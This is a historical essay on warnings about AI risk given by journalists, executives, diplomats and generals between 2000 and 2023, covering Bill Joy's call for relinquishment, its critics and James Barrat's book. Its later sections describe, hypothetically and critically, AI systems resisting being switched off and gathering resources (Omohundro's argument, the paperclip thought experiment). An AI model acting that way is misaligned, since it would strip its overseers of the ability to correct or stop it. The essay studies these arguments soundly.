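# Public warnings about AI risk by journalists, diplomats, military figures and technology executives before GPT-3 and GPT-4

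## Who gave the warnings, and what AI could do at the time

Between 2000 and March 2023, prominent people who worked outside artificial intelligence (AI) research warned the public that the technology could turn out very badly. They included a computer designer, a documentary filmmaker, several company founders, two American generals, a former secretary of state and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Some expected machines to outgrow human control. Others thought that people would stop exercising their own judgement, that armed forces would let software decide whom to kill, or that states racing one another for advantage would start a war by accident. AI means computer procedures for sensing, learning, reasoning and making decisions. For most of these years, each AI program did one narrow job.

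All of these people were non-specialists, meaning that they made their names outside AI research. The label fits the technology executives most loosely. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had helped design three families of microprocessor and much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. But he wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that in his early years in software he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near".

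The worry is much older than Joy. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces it to 1863, when a writer using the name Cellarius predicted in a New Zealand newspaper that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1961 of ways AI could end in catastrophe. Joy's essay of April 2000 is a sensible starting point because a senior figure in the computer industry was now saying something similar in a popular magazine.

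The closing dates follow from what the public could see. In June 2020 the company OpenAI opened GPT-3, a program that writes text on request, to outside users. Before then, a warning about general-purpose AI was a forecast about machines that nobody had built. The period between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a short coda in which a warner could react to a working system. After that the company changed. More than 1,000 technologists, historians and computer scientists called in an open letter that same month for a moratorium on advanced AI, and by May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, had left Google and was giving warnings of his own, as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*

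### The vocabulary of the warnings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. A machine that could improve its own design would become better at making further improvements, so its capability would grow faster and faster. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Specialists have long disagreed about the idea. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008 and 2009. According to Pueyo, its members seem to have assumed that human-level AI would eventually arrive, but they were more sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

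Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction, because a program could escape control and do only local damage. Relinquishment is Joy's word for his remedy, giving up research into technologies that people judge too dangerous.

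The soldiers and diplomats used other terms. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A military keeps a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force. In an AI arms race, states compete for military or strategic advantage through AI, and each speeds up because the others do. None of this requires AGI, since even a missile with a mediocre image-recognition program can select its own targets, though it may choose the wrong ones.

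### The main warners

| Date | Who | Occupation | Where | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Bill Joy | Chief scientist, Sun Microsystems | *Wired* | Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that copy themselves |
| 2013 | James Barrat | Documentary filmmaker | *Our Final Invention* (book) | Superintelligent machines with drives of their own |
| 2014 to 2018 | Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX | Twitter and MIT (2014); US governors' meeting (2017); South by Southwest festival (2018) | Superintelligence as an existential risk |
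| January 2015 | Bill Gates | Co-founder, Microsoft | Question session on Reddit | Superintelligence, some decades after machines take over many jobs |
| March 2015 | Steve Wozniak | Co-founder, Apple | *Australian Financial Review* | Computers that outthink people and take over from them |
| 2016, 2017 | Paul Selva | US Air Force general, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Think-tank talks; Senate hearing | Weapons that decide for themselves to kill |
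| July 2017 | John Allen | Retired US Marine Corps general | *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute, with Amir Husain | Combat too fast for human decisions |
| June 2018 to February 2023 | Henry Kissinger | Former US secretary of state | *The Atlantic*; *The Wall Street Journal*; *The Age of AI* (book) | Decline of human judgement; unstable relations between armed powers |
| November 2018 | António Guterres | UN Secretary-General | Web Summit, Lisbon | Machines with the power to take human lives |
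| March 2021 | Eric Schmidt and Robert Work | Former Google chief executive; former US deputy secretary of defence | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI | The United States losing its lead in AI to China |

These statements vary greatly in weight. Joy and Barrat set out long arguments that a reader can check step by step. Gates wrote a few sentences in answer to a question on a website. Musk made his most famous remark, that AI is probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", in answer to an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aerospace conference on 24 October 2014, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Kissinger returned to the subject for years. The list of articles accompanying his *The Path to AI Arms Control* includes his pieces on AI in *The Atlantic* in June 2018 and August 2019, and in *The Wall Street Journal* in November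 2021 and February 2023.

### What the machines could do

| Date | System | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind, owned by Google) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one |
| March 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Chatted with users of Twitter; it began to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
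| December 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself, with only the rules to start from |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Continued a given opening with several paragraphs of often coherent text |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Translated, answered questions and wrote simple code after seeing a few examples |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Held conversations with anyone who opened a free account |
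| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Accepted images as well as text, and passed a simulated bar exam |

Joy, Barrat, Gates and Wozniak gave their warnings before AlphaGo's match, as Musk did in 2014. The best-known AI achievement at the time was in chess. Programs had been beating world champions since 1997, but they could do nothing except play chess. The warnings were therefore based on trends in computing power and on reasoning about what a more intelligent agent would do. Joy, for instance, expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

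According to Pueyo, the median answers from AI experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. An outsider who worried in 2014 about the middle of the century was therefore using roughly the same dates as the experts, though when human-level AI arrives is a separate question from whether it will be dangerous.

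Kissinger's first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, dwells on Tay, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, all less than three years old when he published it. He wrote that the Go program learned by playing itself from the basic rules, which is true of AlphaZero, but AlphaGo in 2016 had first trained on records of human games. The feat that impressed him most, mastery without human examples, therefore came a year or more later than he implied. His February 2023 article is the only one of these warnings that responds to a chatbot anybody could try, and it appeared less than three weeks before GPT-4.

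### Where the ideas came from

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, built the first reading machine for the blind and later an electronic keyboard that bears his name. By the turn of the century he was better known for his predictions. One was that human minds would be scanned into computers, the subject of an interview in MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000). Joy ran into him during a conference in the autumn of 1998, while sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always taken such talk for science fiction, and hearing it from an engineer with Kurzweil's record shook him.

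Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which predicted near immortality for people who merged with robotic technology. Reading it convinced Joy that Kurzweil had understated the dangers. The passage that troubled him most, about people drifting into dependence on machines, turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber. To his surprise, Joy then found what he saw as support for Kaczynski's argument in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity.

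Barrat came to the subject through the same book. In 2000, while making documentaries, he interviewed both Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and Clarke changed his mind, as Danaylov (2013) relates in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*. Clarke argued that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that if they come to share it with something more intelligent, that thing will steer. In a 2026 interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, Barrat recalled that he had set out around 2009 to write something close to a celebration, with the internet as a kind of giant emergent brain. Then he noticed that the experts whose lectures he attended would spend the last five minutes mentioning that AI might create problems nobody could control. He also said that most of the book's ideas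 were not his own, and credited two researchers in particular, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. Kurzweil prompted both Joy and Barrat in that he persuaded them the machines were coming, but their alarm came from other sources.

The next wave of warnings began in April 2014, when the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking published an article with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and an authority on AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full AI, if developed, "could spell the end of the human race". Like Musk, Hawking was not an AI researcher, but he was the most famous scientist alive, and writers on the subject rarely left him out. Michael Shermer's sceptical 2017 column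 in Scientific American, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, opens with Musk, Hawking and Gates in consecutive sentences. It does not mention Russell, the only one of the four who wrote the April article to have spent his career on AI.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The book examines what might happen once machines surpass people. Its best-known thought experiment, first published in 2003, concerns an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. When the AI runs out of raw materials, it uses whatever atoms are within reach, including those in human bodies. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the AI does exactly what its makers asked for.

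On 3 August Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces that message and a second one from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Musk made the remark at MIT in October. In January 2015 Gates wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Because Gates was agreeing with Musk, their warnings do not count as two independent discoveries of the danger.

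Kissinger was introduced to AI at a conference on transatlantic affairs. He nearly skipped the session on it, which was outside his usual concerns, but stayed when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the world's best Go players. He was amazed that a computer could master the game, and he later arranged informal discussions with people in technology and the humanities.

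The date of that talk is disputed. Time's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview, places it at the 2016 meeting of the Bilderberg group, a private annual gathering of politicians and business leaders, and says Schmidt persuaded Kissinger to attend the lecture. Kissinger gave the year as 2015, both in his essay and in a public conversation in February 2019 that Wladawsky-Berger (2019) describes. 2015 is almost certainly correct. DW listed AI among the topics for Bilderberg in June 2015, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it’s Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among the expected guests. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by the 2016 meeting, so a speaker there would not have described the match as still to come.

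Schmidt set up small seminars for Kissinger every three or four weeks and later wrote *The Age of AI* with him and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He also chaired the national security commission whose final report he and Work presented in 2021. Kissinger spoke at one of the commission's conferences in November 2019.

AI researchers had raised the issue of autonomous weapons with governments before the generals and Guterres took it up. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to study the risks of advanced AI, released an open letter in favour of an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it.

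## Bill Joy's call in 2000 to give up dangerous research

Joy's essay went on sale on 13 March 2000, in the April issue of *Wired*, and Markoff (2000) reported it that day as dissent from within the computer industry. Such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, whereas Joy had co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. A week before the essay appeared, *Fortune* had run a more cheerful article of his, "Digital Wonders", as its cover story. Joy told Markoff that the *Fortune* article dealt with short-term industry matters, while the *Wired* essay was about longer-term forces that would be harder to control.

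Joy's warning covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, by which he chiefly meant machines as intelligent as people. AI is therefore only one of his three dangers, and much of what he wrote applies better to germs than to computers.

### Dependence, competition and copying

Joy quotes at length the passage in Kurzweil's book that had troubled him. It describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In the first, people hand over one decision after another because the machines' choices turn out better, without anyone seizing power or surrendering it. Eventually society becomes too complicated for human beings to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It may exterminate everyone else,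 persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, or keep them comfortable but unfree, like domestic animals.

Joy names Kaczynski only at this point. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Kurzweil had also withheld the name until his readers turned the page, and Joy had been trying the same surprise on friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning.

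Joy took from Moravec an account of how rising prices could drive humans extinct. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected something similar in a completely free market, where robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He acknowledged that governments could tax the robots' output to support people lavishly, perhaps for a long time.

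Joy's own argument was that a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once. He knew from 25 years of work on computer networks that messages could multiply out of control, but at worst this disabled the network. Uncontrolled copying of the new technologies would do damage in the physical world.

Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought that with the new technologies knowledge alone would be enough, so a small group or a single person could cause a catastrophe. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His model was the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who loses his family to a senseless murder and releases a disease in revenge. Governments had developed the older weapons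 in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

Joy grouped the biologist with a grudge and Moravec's robots under self-replication, which hides the fact that the biologist misuses a technology while the robots do harm without anyone misusing them. He introduced robot self-replication late and with little support, writing that once an intelligent robot exists "it is only a small step to a robot species", without explaining why the step is small. Kaczynski's scenario, in which people drift into dependence on machines, does not require self-replication, and Joy hardly developed it despite saying how much it troubled him.

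### The forecasts

| Forecast | Date or probability | Joy's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | Likely by 2030 | Moore's law, with molecular electronics to keep it going |
| An intelligent robot | Possible by 2030 | The same growth in computing power |
| The breakthrough that makes nanotechnological assemblers possible | Quite likely within 20 years | Progress in molecular electronics |
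| Human extinction | At least 30 per cent; no date | An estimate by the philosopher John Leslie |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. A millionfold gain in 30 years means twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Until 1999 Joy had expected the trend to reach physical limits in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical, and Joy came to expect Moore's law to hold for another 30 years.

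The same news changed his mind about nanotechnology. In the 1980s he had enjoyed *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything cheaply. Physicists later persuaded Joy that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. After talking to Hasslacher he reread the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers. They include the "gray goo" problem, in which runaway replicators reduce the living world to dust within days. The first three forecasts in the table therefore all lean on one development in electronics, and if that disappointed, all three would weaken together. (No such assembler had appeared by 2020.)

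Leslie's 30 per cent covers extinction from any cause, and Joy gives no period for it. In a note he adds that the figure rises substantially for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Joy also cites Kurzweil's view that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Both estimates are guesses by thoughtful people, and neither separates out the risk from AI.

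### The atomic scientists and relinquishment

Joy wanted his colleagues to learn from the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who had begun because Hitler might get one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and the first test took place that July. Some of the physicists had worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. In June 1946 the United States offered the United Nations a plan to put nuclear work under an international agency. The plan failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy thought momentum had kept the work going. He believed the builders of the new technologies had less excuse than the physicists, because they faced no enemy and were driven by habit, profit and the urge to know.

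Joy called for relinquishment, to be achieved "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after rejecting two alternatives. Humanity could spread to other planets, but most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow those who left. Engineers could build shields, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler proposed against rogue replicators, but such a system could attack the life on Earth it was meant to protect.

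Joy's precedent for giving up dangerous research was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. He attributed the decision to the realisation that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to duplicate. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The example is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and went on making biological weapons in secret, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

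Joy knew that verification would be hard, and he argued that it gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In 1945, military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were fairly easy to tell apart, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The new technologies have no such dividing line. Joy therefore wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. He proposed new intellectual property protections so that companies could bear the scrutiny. Scientists would adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

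This remedy does not fit his diagnosis well. If a dangerous person needs only knowledge, and no large building or rare materials, inspectors have very little to look for. Joy's system might restrain a drug company or Sun Microsystems, but it is hard to see how it would find Herbert's biologist. Joy also never listed what to give up, so a researcher who wanted to follow the essay in 2000 could not have told which AI work to stop. He seems to have had doubts himself, since he questioned in his interview with Markoff whether anyone could restrain these advances in the commercial world.

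### Whether faster chips would make intelligent machines

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, attacked the weakest part of Joy's argument, the assumption that more computing power would lead to intelligence. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he wrote that faster chips do not make smarter machines, any more than moving your arms faster makes you brighter, and that he could not see the critical technologies for intelligence on the research horizon. Joy offered little support for his intelligent robot except the growth in computing power, and he admitted that he had never had the feeling of designing an intelligent machine when he designed chips and software. He relied largely on Kurzweil and Moravec for the claim that this growth would produce intelligence.

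Kurzweil and Dertouzos then debated the point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil said that machines were already getting smarter, citing a recent conversation he had held with a German speaker through software that recognised, translated and spoke each sentence. He added that a machine need not reach human intelligence to be dangerous, since computer viruses are stupid but can still copy themselves. Dertouzos replied that his own laboratory's systems also understood speech, but only on narrow topics such as the weather or airline bookings, and that this was not intelligence. He ended with a more modest claim than the one in his column, writing that nobody had any basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not be achieved. That claim does not rebut Joy's case, because Joy had asked for great caution even if extinction was merely possible.

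Dertouzos also objected that people cannot judge a technology's consequences in advance. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Arpanet, forerunner of the internet, to save the Pentagon from buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which nobody had intended. Even with hindsight, he wrote, we cannot say whether cars have been good for society. This is a strong argument against drawing up an index of forbidden subjects, but a weaker one against Joy's warning about an engineered plague. As Kurzweil pointed out, nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make new pathogens.

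The two sides disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be. Dertouzos wanted researchers to carry on, stay vigilant and stop when danger was imminent. Joy had written that the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had. Dertouzos also took comfort in his belief that the ratio of good people to evil ones stays about the same through the ages, and that the ratio of good uses of technology to evil ones therefore does too. Joy could accept all of that and still fear how much harm a single evil person would be able to do.

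### Whether society would apply the brakes

*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) appeared a month after Joy's essay. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto research centre, where Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, was a consultant. They recalled the 1950s prediction that every home would have a small nuclear power plant. This never happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the whole industry drastically. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in early 1999, but within a year their makers were facing boycotts. Brown and Duguid complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

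They were partly unfair to Joy. He had mentioned the public's unease about modified food, and the treaties, inspections and professional oaths he proposed are all social controls. But he wrote as though society had yet to develop such controls, and they were right that some were already working. Their examples don't settle the question, because a nuclear power station is large and expensive and a seed company has customers who can refuse to buy, while Joy was warning about dangers that would need no large facilities.

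Brown and Duguid (2001) responded to Joy's warning about gray goo in *Don't Count Society Out*, arguing that replication always depends on the environment. Tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread across the sea floor off France and California because it found a suitable habitat with no predators. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. According to the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled surroundings, so whoever controls the surroundings controls the replicator. This is a better argument about gray goo than Joy's, which was mainly a quotation from Drexler.

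Brown and Duguid's argument works less well for computers. Their final safeguard was the user's power to disconnect or shut down, which people have lost in Kaczynski's passage. They conceded in a note that rich countries had become remarkably dependent on fragile networks, but they did not pursue the point.

They were dismissive of robots, writing that machines could not learn in any significant way. This was true of the robots of 2000 but not of AlphaZero. They also cited Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT where experts in the field collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The rating is useful evidence that Moravec's view was not representative of his profession, but it gives little indication of the experts' reasons.

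Their best historical case was the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and food production only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid suggested that such warnings can prevent what they predict because people act on them, and they thanked Joy for his. But they also noted that Malthus's calculations had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and that a society that overestimates a threat may come to treat civil liberties as a luxury. Joy was open to that criticism, since he acknowledged that the inspections he proposed would reduce people's privacy.

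### How much to give up

In his reply, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted nearly all of Joy's premises and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy when critics called the dangers impossible. He disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology, and Kurzweil understood Joy as wanting to abandon a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil supported only "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid particular things within a field.

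He argued that abandoning biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology, he said, because it was the direction miniaturisation was taking in thousands of separate laboratories. Any company or country that dropped out would fall behind economically. And a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. This last argument is a strong one against Joy, who had said himself that the new weapons would need no large facilities.

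Kurzweil gave examples of what he would forbid. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator carries no instructions for copying itself and must fetch them from a secure central server, so operators can refuse to send them. Kurzweil wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance alongside such rules.

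He offered the computer virus as a test case. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences had evolved, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He granted that computer viruses do not kill, but argued that this was why the response to them was so relaxed, and that the response to a lethal replicator would be far more intense. That may be so, but a society can live through a thousand bad computer viruses while it improves its defences, and it might not survive its first failure to stop a replicator of the sort Joy described.

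It is hard to say whether Kurzweil read Joy correctly, because Joy was vague. His phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" could mean a whole field or a few recipes. Joy had also called rice with added vitamin A probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, so he apparently did not want to shut down genetic engineering. After talking to Joy in public and in private, Kurzweil reported that both believed technology would and should progress. A larger problem with Kurzweil's reply is that he raised the question of whether robots cleverer than people would stay friendly but never returned to it. All his examples of fine-grained relinquishment involve physical things that copy themselves.

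### The readers' letters and what followed

Joy's peers were mostly unmoved at first. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) reported that Silicon Valley was not impressed. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightened them. His explanation of why people make such predictions does not show that Joy's was false. Danny Hillis, who built supercomputers, had told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with machines, but the passage that had alarmed Joy described people losing control through gradual change.

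Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but welcomed it because he thought engineers had a duty to discuss how their work affected society. He asked why Joy had considered only three technologies when computing had already raised hard questions. For example, veterinarians were putting identity chips in pets, and Karin asked whether children would be next, and then everybody.

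*Wired*'s readers were kinder. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to an online discussion group that had been attacking the essay, reported that the July issue gave about ten pages to 85 replies, most of them favourable. The sender had hoped to see Joy harshly criticised and was disappointed, which makes the report more credible. But the magazine chose which letters to print, and readers could applaud Joy for raising the subject without agreeing to give up research. The novelist Bruce Sterling, for example, approved of Joy's public moral crisis and joked that one should always have the crisis first. Vernor Vinge, another novelist, thought it was probably a bad idea to relinquish anything if the enforcers would have to keep it in order to police everyone else.

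Joy's proposals for institutions were modest compared with the dangers he described. He had twice raised the issues at events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. Brown and Duguid noted that by 2001 the Foresight Institute had guidelines for nanotechnology research, which followed the example of the National Institutes of Health on recombinant DNA. These guidelines were the closest thing to a rule in the debate, and none of Joy's critics proposed anything similar for research on intelligent machines.

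## Journalists and executives on losing control of AI, 2013 to 2023

Joy's critics mostly responded to his warnings about germs and microscopic machines, and hardly anyone in that debate asked what an intelligent machine would do. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) is almost entirely about that question. No other journalist of the period explained the argument that people could lose control of AI as fully, and the technology executives who gave warnings over the next few years usually mentioned only one or two of its steps.

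### Barrat's argument

Barrat described the steps in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview about the book. Computers already beat people at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and searching large collections of data, and he expected them eventually to beat people at AI research too. They would then be able to improve themselves very quickly, which is Good's intelligence explosion. They would pursue the goals their makers gave them, and to succeed they would gather energy and money and try to stop anyone switching them off. People would end up sharing the planet with machines thousands or millions of times more intelligent than themselves. Barrat expected this within the century, and he thought half a dozen companies and nations might have computers as intelligent as people in as little as ten years.

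The jump from "better than people at AI research" to "thousands of times more intelligent" is large. A machine slightly better than the best researchers would make progress slightly faster. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier to find, and on how long the machine has to wait for new chips and slow experiments. Barrat's examples don't support the jump, because the programs that won at chess and *Jeopardy!* had not designed themselves.

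Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a reason why intelligent machines could be dangerous. A machine whose only goal is to win chess games can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more processors, and the money and electricity they need, because they would help it play better. Even if nobody programmed it to be greedy or to value its own survival, it would protect itself and gather resources because both help it win. The same would be true if its goal were to pick stocks or explore space, and Bostrom's paperclip machine works in the same way. Science News' short review of *Our Final Invention* lists three such motives: efficiency, self-protection and resource acquisition. Almost any goal would give a machine a use for at least one of them, so Omohundro's argument covers harmless goals as well as malicious ones.

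Omohundro's argument assumes a machine that makes plans about the real world and can take into account that it is part of that world and could be unplugged. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched only for good moves on the board. Nothing in that search would have led it to protect its power supply, and making it stronger at chess would not have changed that. Nobody had built the kind of machine Omohundro described by 2013, so the narrow programs of the time were poor evidence for or against his argument.

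Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, seemed to reply directly. He said that the desire to dominate socially goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and that AI systems won't have any testosterone, according to NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Omohundro could agree with that, because his chess machine has no desire to dominate anybody. LeCun's reply works better against Barrat, who told his interviewer that machines would develop "drives much like our own" and would beg, borrow and steal to get what they needed. According to Science News, Barrat also thought that an AI would become self-aware and lose interest in remaining under human control. Omohundro's argument doesn't need this claim, which is open to the kind of reply LeCun gave.

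Barrat also went too far when he wrote that machines with human-level intelligence would probably be "unpredictable and inscrutable all of the time". He can't have meant this literally, since he was predicting that they would protect themselves and gather resources. He could have made his point just as well with the weaker claim that people may be able to predict that a machine will try to get more electricity without being able to predict how.

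Kurzweil gave Barrat a different reason for optimism in two interviews. He expected people to merge with machines, which would make superintelligence at least partly human and therefore safe. Barrat answered that humans aren't reliably safe either, because nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence rises sharply, and because humans have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack.

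### Secrecy, military money and too little safety work

Barrat thought profit would keep companies developing AI whatever the danger. A computer with the abilities of a human brain would be the most lucrative product in history, because a buyer could set thousands of them to work around the clock on new drugs or weapons. Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets with competitors, and the US Department of Defense would not open its laboratories to China. Many researchers had contracts with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and did not want to raise matters they considered political. Barrat counted 56 nations developing battlefield robots and expected armed forces to turn each generation of AI into weapons.

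The incentives are much better evidence than the secrecy. They are real, and they would push companies forward even if every manager were worried. Companies keep quiet about mediocre products as well as dangerous ones, so an outsider can't tell from Google's silence how close it was to human-level AI.

Barrat said that his contribution was to warn about misuse on the way to human-level AI. Joy and others had already described what might happen afterwards. Barrat gave the example of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, which had built data-mining tools and used them on the records of millions of phone calls. He thought the tools were too powerful for the agency to use responsibly. This part of his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on Omohundro's reasoning.

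Barrat wrote that almost the only groups studying how to keep advanced AI safe were Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. He seems to have been right about how small the effort was. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. Barrat blamed the neglect partly on normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as they always have. But he also acknowledged that some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Even if normalcy bias explains their opinion, that doesn't show they were wrong.

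Barrat wanted AI developers to follow the example of the biologists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, who suspended their experiments, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. He also wanted companies and governments to form a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to share ideas about security. Omohundro had suggested a technical approach he called scaffolding, in which developers would build an AI they could prove was safe, use it to help build a more capable one that was also provably safe, and so on. Barrat thought the obvious solution, giving machines a moral sense, was extremely hard because people disagree about morality and change their minds over time.

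Unlike AI developers, the biologists at Asilomar were not guarding the most lucrative product in history from one another. Barrat had just explained why companies and armies would refuse to share what they knew, and his only answer was to hope that public awareness would force them to.

### How reviewers received the book

The most detailed review of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* appeared on Scientific American's blog network. The reviewer disclosed his reasons to favor the book: he knew Barrat, it cited his research, and he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He accepted the central argument and illustrated it with an AI that turns the galaxy into a supercomputer to win at chess. He also welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he thought dangerously optimistic.

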